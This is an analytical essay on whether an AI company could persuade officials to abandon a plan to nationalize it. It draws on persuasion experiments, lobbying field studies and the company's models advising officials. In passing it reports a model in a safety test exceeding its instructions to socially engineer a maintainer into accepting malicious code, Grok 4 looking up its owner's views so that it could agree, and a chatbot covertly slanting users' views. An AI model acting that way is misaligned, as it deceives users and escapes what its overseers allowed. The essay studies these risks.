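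Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. (Chen and colleagues, with newer models, found no such gain on average.) Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

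Tailoring the argument to the listener helped little. The models received each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) also found that tailored messages did little better than a single generic one.

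These results count against the opening scenario, where the system writes a different paper for every official. But age and party are poor guides to what a committee chair wants. A company would know her district, her voting record and the bill she has spent three years trying to pass, and the AI in the experiments had no information of that kind.

The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected 500 conversations that combined the most effective models, instructions and training. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those initially opposed. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

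However, the errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. A company would have good reason to check its facts, because a wrong figure that has no consequences in a survey could discredit a whole lobbying campaign.

### More facts in one conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of factual claims in a conversation, so each doubling of the number of claims should add the same amount of persuasion.

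Their figures allow a rough estimate of that amount. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12, and their effects differed by 4.2 points. Going from 12 claims to 37 takes log₂(37/12) ≈ 1.62 doublings, so each doubling adds about 4.2 / 1.62 ≈ 2.6 points.

Doubling again to 74 claims would then add 2.6 points, as would a further doubling to 148. Between 12 and 37 claims, each extra claim added about 0.17 points on average. Between 37 and 74 it would add 0.07, and between 74 and 148 less than 0.04. In the 2025 experiments, where a typical conversation contained only about six claims, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points. If that rate held at higher counts, going from 37 claims to 74 would add 11 points instead of 2.6.

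Even the 2.6 figure is unreliable, because it comes from two versions of the AI that also differed in speed and length, and because it depends on the curve keeping its shape well beyond the number of claims the AI actually made.

Reading time also limits how many claims the AI can make in a conversation. The unrestricted AI wrote almost 300 words per reply over six or seven replies, or about 1,900 words. At the same density, 74 claims would take 3,800 words. Someone reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute would need 16 minutes to read that, which is longer than the typical conversation lasted and leaves no time to answer. The AI could pack the claims more tightly, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to tell what matters.

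A company would probably run out of good arguments against nationalization. There are only so many important facts about the cost of compensation or the risk that engineers will resign, and a sensible advocate uses the best ones early, so later claims are likely to be weak.

### How quickly the effect fades

Decay, the loss of a persuasive effect over time, is a separate problem from saturation. An AI could be far more persuasive than any person on the day of the conversation, but its effect could still be gone a year later.

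*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the latest version of the study of debaters and canvassers, includes a follow-up from September 2026. In it, 2,782 participants from the three opinion experiments rated the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

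In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. If an effect kept losing 60% of its strength every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, whereas about 14% of the AI's effect remained in the later study. The studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

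For a vote next week, decay is a minor problem. If the AI's 12.9-point effect faded at the rate measured in 2025, about 5 points would be left after a month, so the effect after a week should be between 5 and 13 points. A company that knew the date of the vote could hold its conversations just before it, and a legislator who returned to her old opinion after voting would not change the result.

A threat that lasts for years is much harder for the company to counter. A government that drops a takeover plan in March can revive it in November, when most of the officials will have drifted back towards their earlier views. The company has to defeat every attempt, because a nationalization is difficult to undo. Delays are often easy to obtain in politics, which helps the company, but it would need to keep obtaining them.

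The company could keep talking to the same officials. Suppose an official has one conversation a month, each adds the full 12.9 points, and 60% of the accumulated effect fades before the next. The effect would climb for a few months, then swing between about 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 just before the next. Decay alone can therefore make the effect of repeated contact level off. In practice, officials would also get bored and the company would repeat itself, which would lower these figures. If part of each conversation's effect were permanent, they would be higher.

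Nobody knows which matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test, and a company's campaign would consist almost entirely of them.

### Acting against one's own interest

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that persuasion has a limit that better AI won't raise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say that relatively few tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so severe that AI far outperforms people. In many other tasks, including geopolitical forecasting and persuasion, they think outcomes depend partly on chance, some error is unavoidable, and skilled people already do about as well as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

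The argument from chance suits forecasting better than persuasion. A scandal that no forecaster could foresee can decide an election. A persuader, though, helps bring about the outcome, so the argument applies to persuasion only if people's willingness to act against their interests depends mostly on things no persuader can influence. That is plausible for a minister who has staked her career on the takeover, because she can weigh every argument against what she would lose. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict this without trying to demonstrate it.

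*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, points out that a plateau in human performance may not be the limit of what is possible. Human predictions of protein structure had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Persuasion differs, however, because a minister, unlike a protein, has a stake in the answer.

The same reply argues that events are already proving the prediction wrong. It cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually beat people in one-on-one debates. But those people were not trained persuaders, and nobody was asked to give anything up. The reply also cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. These are much closer to what the prediction is about, because the people lost their lives. But they are individual cases with no human persuader for comparison, so they can't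 show that AI persuades better than trained people. They do give reason to doubt that 14-minute conversations reveal everything that weeks of contact can do to a susceptible person.

The donation experiment is a weak test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, even though talking to the AI increased people's gifts by over three times as much as talking to a professional canvasser did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier evaluation, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. In the newer experiment, people gave away part of a £1 bonus, which is hardly acting against one's interest in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor mean.

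They also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. Slow typing seems to be another such weakness, and coached debaters tied with an AI that had to write at their speed. The donation result therefore doesn't refute the prediction, but it does count against their broader idea that skilled humans are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text and when little is at stake.

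The prediction applies only to officials who would lose something by dropping the plan to nationalize the company. The minister who proposed it would lose something, and so might a security chief who expects to be blamed for the next theft. A finance minister who dreads the compensation bill could be glad of an excuse to drop the plan.

### Finding what officials already want

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Damon Binder (2026) bases a case for very strong AI persuasion on people like that finance minister. Binder argues that people are easiest to persuade when the action is truly in their interest, since the persuader then only has to show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. Such honest persuasion sets a minimum for how persuasive an AI could be, and Binder expects even this minimum to be well beyond human ability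 for a sufficiently intelligent model.

The title's comparison is to traders who stand ready to buy and sell shares and keep a small margin on each deal. Two people may have nothing to offer each other directly, but someone who knows what a hundred people want can arrange exchanges among them and take a cut.

Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. Johnson treated the 203 Senate committee seats as tradable, and persuaded senators to swap until more of them had the seats they wanted. He learned who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass, and who only needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators dealt with him even though they disliked and distrusted him.

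That last detail helps a company, whose motives every official would suspect. If an offer is plainly good for the official, it doesn't matter much who makes it. Binder also explains why people might go along with something they would regret as a group. An official who turns down a good deal bears the whole loss and does almost nothing to stop the company from making deals with everyone else.

But much of what Johnson did was bargaining rather than persuasion, and it depended on his influence over committee seats. A company that offered officials personal favours would be bribing them. Only a narrower part of Binder's argument concerns persuasion. For example, the AI might notice that a new inspection law would give the security chief most of what he wants from a takeover at a fraction of the cost, and show him why.

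In that example the company stays in private hands by accepting inspectors. Deals that benefit both sides will often look like this, because the government wants control over something and will not drop its plan for nothing. A company that relied on Binder's method could well avoid nationalization but end up with soft nationalization.

The method is also limited because it can only find gains that exist. If the head of government does better by taking the company over than under any arrangement the company could accept, there is no honest case to make. The AI would also have to know what officials want, and people planning a takeover have good reason to hide that from the company. Binder expects people to reveal more to an AI that keeps solving their problems. This seems right for officials who already use the company's model every day, but much less likely for the rest.

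Binder, Narayanan and Kapoor can all be right. An AI could be no better than a good lobbyist at talking officials into harming themselves, but far better at finding a version of the company's plan that harms none of them. Their conclusions differ on how many of the officials who matter could be made better off by leaving the company alone, which depends more on the politics of the particular takeover than on the model.

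### Whether a small edge is enough

Whether persuasion levels off hardly matters if the company needs only a slight advantage over human persuaders. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* defends this view against a friend of the author's, who held that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice when someone is gaining influence by unusual means and push back. The essay replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over large states with ordinary human abilities, and that an AI with slightly better abilities could do the same through human allies.

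These men were also lucky, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. It proposes backing many allies at once, dropping those who get nowhere, and waiting for a crisis. That could suit an AI with plenty of time and a free choice of whom to approach. A company under threat has neither, since the government decides who handles the takeover and when. The men also had armed followers, so their success is doubtful evidence about persuasion.

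A small edge would still be worth having when a decision is close. A nationalization plan might depend on one undecided official and have an even chance of going ahead. If a better AI raised the company's chance of stopping the plan from 50% to 55%, the owners of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would gladly pay for it, but they would still have a 45% chance of losing the company. A reliable defence would require either a much larger effect or a government that was already close to giving up.

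The first commenter on the essay gives an evolutionary reason to expect AI to have only a small edge over humans in persuasion. People who could persuade others have probably long had more surviving children, so evolution has shaped the human mind for persuasion as it never did for mathematics. The commenter therefore expects AI to surpass humans in mathematics long before it does in persuasion, but is not confident, because language models already seem to argue rather well.

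The timing has not really supported this comment. In late 2025, AI models were already out-persuading elite debaters in text. They beat professional canvassers in the spring of 2026, at about the time another AI disproved a central conjecture in geometry. But the comment fits the details of those experiments better. Evolution would have favoured people who were persuasive in company, at the speed of speech. There was no selection pressure to match the volume of text that gave the AI its lead. On that view, the company's advantage should be largest with officials who decide by reading, and smallest with those who decide after a long conversation in person.

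## Whether officials can be brought to listen

Officials who decide by reading are a good audience for a persuasive AI, but they still have to read what it writes. Premise 3 is that the company can get officials, or the people they rely on, to give its case some attention. Most persuasion experiments can't test this, because the researchers paid participants for their attention.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

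In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller separated persuasion into two steps. A person first receives a message, by coming across it and taking in what it says, and then accepts or rejects it. A campaign's effect is roughly the share of the intended audience that receives its message, multiplied by how far the message moves those people. If an argument moves the people who receive it by 13 points, but only one in a hundred of the intended audience receives it, opinion across the whole audience moves by 0.13 points.

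Zaller also noticed that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but know enough to reject the ones that clash with their views. Officials are an extreme case, so a company may reach them easily but struggle to persuade them.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their survey experiments, the chatbots of the time were about as persuasive as a campaign video. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. One advertisement, which offered $1 for a conversation, reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote the chatbot at least two messages.

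They estimated that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. But this comparison depends on their assumption that a video would keep only 1% of the effect it had in a survey when shown in the real world, while the chatbot would keep its whole effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked about video. The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the cost of video to about $7 per voter, well below the chatbot's.

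Hearing from affected companies is part of an official's job, and a government planning a takeover will usually have to talk to the company about compensation, staff and the handover. In this respect an official is more like a paid participant than a voter. A response rate of 0.9% would mean about two conversations with the two hundred officials in the opening scenario, but that rate is for a Facebook advertisement, and companies don't lobby ministers that way.

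In the large British experiments of 2025, as Simon notes, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. An official who only skims the company's brief therefore gets the weaker form of persuasion. The conversation may not need to be long, though. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why talking to an AI weakens people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to be brief cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably reducing the effect. Most people can read 588 words in under three minutes, so even a busy minister might have time to read that much.

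### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A field experiment by Kalla and colleagues, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), is the most direct test of what happens when people don't have to listen. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group got a custom-built chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second got the same chatbot without those instructions. The third got the same chatbot as the second, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

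Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. With a typical spread, a shift of 0.034 would move someone from the middle of the group past about 1% of the others, and a shift of 0.36 would move them past about 14%. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

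Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for ordinary voters. The implications for officials are less clear, because the result has two possible explanations.

The covert effect was about 9% of the open one, perhaps because the topic came up too rarely. If a covert argument worked as well as an open one and none of the effect faded, this result would mean that only about one participant in ten discussed the topic with the chatbot during the eight weeks. That is believable, since few people ask a chatbot about economic policy while planning meals or fixing a spreadsheet.

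The covert arguments may also have been weaker because they had less room for evidence. A chatbot that has to slip its case into an answer about mortgage rates can include little evidence, while one in a conversation devoted to the policy can include plenty. *Just the Facts* found that an AI became much less persuasive when it was told to argue without evidence. The secrecy itself probably made little difference, since telling participants in that study that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

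These explanations lead to very different predictions for an official who asks her AI assistant about AI policy every working day. Suppose each occasion has the same effect. If the topic came up twice for a typical participant, an official who met the covert argument on all 40 working days of an eight-week period would have 20 times the exposure and would move by 0.68 standard deviations, nearly twice as far as after the open conversation. If the topic came up 20 times for a typical participant, she would move by only 0.07. Neither figure is a forecast, because repeated arguments lose force and effects fade, but the gap between them shows how much the number of occasions matters. The experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion fails with people who seldom raise the subject, but weaker evidence about an official working on the takeover, who would raise it constantly.

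### What has happened outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion is missing from the real world, based mainly on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Campaigns also tried chatbots that text voters, and one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

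The advertisements provide little evidence for or against this argument. AI made them cheaper to produce, but viewers watched them as they would any other advertisement and couldn't argue back. An election result also has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one technique.

The chatbot figures are more relevant. At that reply rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. Even if all of those who replied moved by 13 points, as participants in the experiments did, average opinion among the 100,000 would move by only about 0.2 points. Polls that were off by four points could not have detected that shift. So we would expect to see no swing even if AI is as persuasive in conversation as the experiments suggest. Of the voters who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, several times longer than the conversations in those experiments.

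Foreign influence operations have had the same trouble finding an audience. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence campaigns that used its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Linch also sees little effect outside experiments, but thinks models may be more persuasive than studies suggest, because researchers can't ethically let a model lie freely or cultivate someone for months, and newer models are available by the time they publish. Campaigns may also be under-using models. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates who, in the last days before the midterms, were still experimenting with chatbots that worked from campaign-approved material. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead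 of midterms?* (2026) found that some in the political texting industry expect a revolution, while others think AI can't rescue a limited and annoying medium.

Under-use is a plausible explanation for a congressional campaign, but a weaker one for intelligence services, which have money, few scruples and years of practice. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions more deliberate uses of AI for influence. State-linked workers used it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies, and extremist groups used it to scale up recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model given a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that such cases don't show how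 effective AI influence is.

Simon thinks the obstacle to AI persuasion is getting attention, while Linch suspects it is a lack of broader skill. The difference hardly matters for voters, since either would produce the weak results we see, but it matters a great deal for officials. If attention is the obstacle, a company that officials already listen to could get close to the full effect seen in experiments. If AI is poor at building relationships and choosing its moment, the company would gain much less from access to officials. The evidence from voters and social media fits Simon's view slightly better, because the failures were mostly failures to get an audience. Nobody has comparable evidence from officials.

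### Meetings with officials

One way to reach an official is to ask for a meeting, and the request is more likely to succeed if the office knows it comes from political donors. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organization that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members who lived in their districts. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the organization told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others.

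The experiment measured only who got a meeting, and it covered legislators rather than the security officials and government lawyers who would plan a takeover. Still, it shows that money helps people get access, and large AI companies have plenty of money. The heads of these companies can usually see a minister without having to show that they are donors.

An AI's skill in argument does little to get the company a meeting, and it may lose much of its advantage once the meeting starts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI beat elite debaters in text largely by producing more information than they could type. In a minister's office, the company's chief executive does the talking and can convey only as much as a person can say in the time, even from notes that an AI may have helped to write. The AI might help more by predicting what the minister will ask, or by working out which of the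 company's executives she would rather hear from.

The company could get around this by giving officials something they can question themselves, such as a chatbot loaded with its cost estimates and legal analysis. A curious aide might spend an hour with it. This would recreate the experiments' conditions almost exactly, with a willing reader and unlimited facts, though officials would know who had supplied the chatbot and why.

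A company that approaches officials clumsily could lose the access it already has. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines how people penalize campaigns that use AI or try to persuade them. Participants in the United States and Britain imagined that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them about a political issue, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot that adapted its arguments to their concerns. An annoyed committee chair can do the company more harm than an annoyed voter, who can only ignore the next message, because she can stop returning the company's calls and tell her colleagues why.

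### Staff and outside experts

Much of what a minister knows about a takeover will come from aides, civil servants and outside specialists, so a company can reach her without meeting her. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), an influential account of how lobbyists use this route, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly look for legislators who already agree with them and help those legislators do more of what they already wanted to do, rather than try to change legislators' minds.

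The reasoning starts from legislators' limited staff time, which they have to divide among many issues. Suppose a committee member dislikes the takeover bill, but properly challenging its cost estimates would take 60 hours of staff work and her office can spare only 15, so she lets the bill pass without a fight. If a lobbyist supplies the other 45 hours of work, in the form of analysis, draft questions and advice on how colleagues are likely to vote, she goes ahead with the challenge. Her opinion of the bill hasn't changed, but she now has enough help to act on it. Hall and Deardorff compared this to a matching grant, because the help is most valuable to legislators who are already putting in effort.

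On this account, access is much less of a problem than it looks. A sympathetic official wants the help and may well ask for it. It also suits what AI did well in the petition experiments, where it was better at getting sympathizers to act than at getting opponents to. A company with a strong model could offer every friendly office in a legislature the services of a research department, at almost no cost to itself. (Whether lobbying of any kind changes how legislators vote is a separate question.)

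Some of this help falls outside persuasion as defined here. Explaining why a cost estimate is wrong counts as persuasion, but doing 45 hours of free work for a legislator is closer to a gift, and ethics rules in many countries limit the gifts officials can accept.

AI also makes this kind of help less valuable. If an office can rent a good model for a few dollars, its own aide can draft the questions in an afternoon, without wondering what a lobbyist left out. The company would then have less to offer than lobbyists did in 2006, when analysis took people days or weeks. Its one remaining advantage would be that only it knows in detail how its model works, which engineers would be hard to replace, and what would break if the army took over its data centres. A government can't get that information from a competitor, so it has to listen to someone who knows.

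Some evidence suggests that the people who inform an official's staff affect what the staff believe. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior aides in the US Congress and found that they systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. They may have chosen those groups because they already saw the public that way, so the survey can't show that the groups caused the errors. But if the groups do have some influence on aides, a company could use the same route to change what a legislator thinks her voters want, without having to persuade the voters themselves.

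Outside experts are harder to subsidize quietly, because their value to a minister depends on their independence. But they read long arguments for a living, so they are unusually easy to reach with a good brief. If the company honestly convinced a think-tank analyst, the analyst would take its case to officials without raising the suspicion that the company usually does. No experiment has tested whether AI can persuade specialists on their own subject.

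### Letters from constituents

Legislators or their staff also pay attention to mail. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. They had GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, write hundreds of advocacy letters on six political issues, and sent about 35,000 emails, some written by AI and some by people, to roughly 7,200 American state legislators. On three of the issues, AI and human letters got replies at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, the reply rate for AI letters was lower by about two percentage points on average.

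So even in 2020, legislators' offices replied to AI-written letters about as often as to human ones. But a reply is weak evidence of attention, since a staff member may have sent a standard paragraph without passing anything on. The experiment also took place before most offices had reason to suspect that AI was writing to them. By late 2026 they do suspect it with good reason, and they will probably discount all unfamiliar mail, including letters from real constituents.

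Companies tried to manufacture public opinion before they had language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of them, and its contractors had mostly made up people's support. The commission repealed the rule, but the comments probably made little difference, because its chairman had wanted to repeal it from the start. The contractors paid fines, and the fraud embarrassed the industry.

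Tadepalli describes a more recent case, in which hundreds of fake social media accounts argued against limits on chip exports and for letting Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they convinced anybody.

A company could stay honest by using AI to find real people who object to the takeover and get them to write to their legislator. A low response rate would matter less here. If the company texted half a million people in a legislator's district and 1.7% replied, it would have 8,500 conversations. The smaller of the two effects in the petition experiments was 12.8 percentage points. If the AI raised the share of those people who wrote by the same amount, the office would get about 1,100 extra letters from real constituents. That estimate is generous, because writing a letter takes more effort than signing a petition and many people who reply to a text message soon lose interest. Many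 offices would still notice a tenth of that number.

Mass-produced AI conversation probably gives a company the most new power through this route, but the route also has the narrowest reach. Letters put pressure on people who have to win elections. If the head of government can order the takeover on the advice of a few security officials, those officials may never see the letters.

### The company's own models inside government

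The last route is the company's own model. If officials already use it to summarize documents and draft advice, the company can reach them throughout the working day without an appointment.

Governments bought these systems quickly. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, and Google charged less. In December 2025 the Department of War opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for about three million military and civilian staff, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The British civil service has its own AI tools, called Humphrey, built on models from several of the same companies.

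Such arrangements can change within months. In February 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. No public record shows which model, if any, advises the officials who would decide on a takeover in late 2026. A contract is also evidence only that a department has a model, not of how officials use it. Officials who use it to tidy up emails give the company far less opportunity to persuade them than those who ask it which policy to recommend.

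No public evidence shows that a model used inside a government has given advice slanted towards its maker. Outside government, there is some evidence of models deferring to their owners. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, who controls xAI, before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said that when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree. The company then changed the model's instructions. By xAI's account, nobody had told the model to do this, so a slant towards a model's maker could arise without anyone intending it. But users noticed this case within days because they could see the searches on their screens.

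A subtler bias could favour the company even if its model had no loyalty to it. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own writing above other text that human judges consider equally good. If a ministry used an AI to summarize and rank submissions on the takeover plan, a submission the company wrote with the same model might rank higher than it deserves. Nobody has tested this with real policy documents. A ministry could reduce the risk by also using another company's model.

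The eight-week experiment comes closest to testing deliberate slanting, and the covert effect was tiny. But its participants had little reason to bring up the policy being tested, whereas an official drafting takeover papers with the company's assistant would discuss the takeover constantly. She would also be asking the assistant for advice, so it could make its case without changing the subject.

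A government can stop its officials from using the company's AI at any time, and one planning a takeover has an obvious reason to do so before revealing the plan. The company's best chance of persuading officials would come earlier, in the months when they were still asking their AI assistants whether AI companies needed tighter control at all and did not yet see the company as an opponent.

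## Whether officials are harder to persuade than the public

Once a government has announced a takeover plan, every official working on it knows what the company wants. Premise 4 is that the company can still change these officials' minds by arguing its case. The large experiments on AI persuasion recruited members of the public, so most of the evidence on this premise comes from two related kinds of research. Political scientists have tested how legislators and mayors respond to lobbyists, voters and researchers. In other experiments, researchers told members of the public something about an AI's motives before it tried to persuade them.

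### Lobbyists and voters

Human lobbyists provide a surprisingly low baseline. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with working lobbyists in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Each lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about bills that mattered to the people the lobbyist represented. None of the experiments detected any effect on legislators' public positions.

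The first lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had been an intern in the legislature of a southern state and knew many of its members. The experiment covered 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans, such as an income tax cut for those with disabilities. The researchers assigned him 24 legislators, and he met 22 of them in their offices to brief them on four of the bills. A member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. The researchers then checked which bills each legislator had formally backed as a cosponsor.

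Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills in the comparison group, 13.5% of those assigned to the veteran and 26.7% of those assigned to the staff member. But by chance, the staff member had been assigned more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that he raised cosponsorship by 4.0 percentage points and that the veteran lowered it by 1.2. The margin of error for the staff member's effect runs from about −2 to 10 points, so this experiment alone can't show that the messenger mattered. But in a similar experiment a year earlier, the same staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. Legislators probably used the information when it came from someone they saw as neutral.

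The other three experiments took place in a northern state and covered about 200 legislators each. Lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed legislators randomly assigned research on student aid or building grants and asked for public support on Twitter. In the last experiment, about half the legislators heard nothing from the lobbyist. Hardly any legislators tweeted, whether or not they had received the research. This is weaker evidence, since a legislator can take a lobbyist's side without tweeting about it. In at least two of the experiments, the researchers also left out party leaders, whom a company facing a takeover would approach first. In one case, this was because the lobbyist refused to let chance decide whether he contacted them.

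Voters seem to have much more influence. In 2011, Michigan's legislature was considering a bill to require every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which of the state's legislators would receive phone calls from their own constituents. A consulting firm rang voters, described the bill, and offered to put supporters through to their legislator. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

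Bergan had found an even larger effect in a New Hampshire experiment published in 2009. A coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces got its supporters to email randomly chosen legislators. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), 50CAN's guide for campaigners, says the experiment included 120 legislators. Bergan recalls in *Ask the expert* (2023) that the emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 points. They had no effect on procedural votes, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to stall a bill rather than defeat it.

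### Why voters did better than lobbyists

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the margin of error in the veteran's experiment rules out a gain of more than about 3 points. However, cosponsoring a bill is different from voting for it.

A likelier explanation is that a voter's call tells a legislator something new, while a lobbyist's briefing is what she would have expected to hear in any case. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that many engineers would resign after a takeover. If resignations were likely, the company would certainly warn her about them. If they were unlikely, it would probably warn her anyway, say 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives her new estimate:

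(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The warning has raised her estimate from 50% to 51%. Suppose she had instead heard it from an engineer with no stake in the outcome, who would give it 80% of the time if resignations were likely and 20% of the time if they weren't. Her estimate should then have risen from 50% to 80%.

This calculation does not include the company's eloquence, so wording the same warning more skilfully has no added effect on an official who reasons this way. The company has to show her evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false, such as signed statements from the engineers. Real officials are not perfect reasoners, and skilled wording may well affect them. But the calculation explains how a well-connected lobbyist could meet 22 legislators in person and apparently change nothing.

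According to Camp and colleagues, an experiment by Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them.

There are other explanations too. The lobbyists contacted each legislator only once or twice on an issue, and *Writing your representatives*, an online essay that compares these studies, points out that lobbying is supposed to work through long relationships. (Legislators who received the colleges' research two years running were no more supportive than the rest, but two emails a year are too few to build a relationship.) The bills were also largely finished when the lobbyists got involved, and lobbyists may have more influence while someone is still deciding what a bill should contain. The setting can also matter, for reasons that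 have little to do with argument. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbyists didn't change legislators' positions by meeting their staff in the capitol building, but did by taking the same kind of staff to dinner, which an AI can't do.

The results for voters may not carry over to a fight about nationalization either. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), Bergan warns that bullying was fairly obscure as an issue and the parties had no settled positions on it. He expects smaller effects on more prominent and polarizing issues, and a plan to take over a leading AI company would get heavy news coverage.

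Sending more messages would not necessarily help either. The Michigan researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator, and the larger numbers had no detectable advantage over the smallest. New Hampshire legislators received only about three emails each, but each represented only about 3,000 people. At the same rate, a legislator with half a million constituents would need to receive about 500 emails. A company using AI to recruit letter writers could plausibly generate that many, but nobody knows whether the number of emails per constituent is what matters. Legislators also adapt. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that once messages had become cheap to generate, their number made no difference on prominent issues and counted against the campaign on obscure ones.

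### How officials respond to evidence

Officials sometimes act on evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this at a convention for Brazilian mayors. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on a simple policy, sending people letters reminding them to pay their taxes. A presenter described studies from several countries which found that such letters work. Another 937 mayors were not invited, and 15 to 24 months later, 32% of their towns were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised a town's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points.

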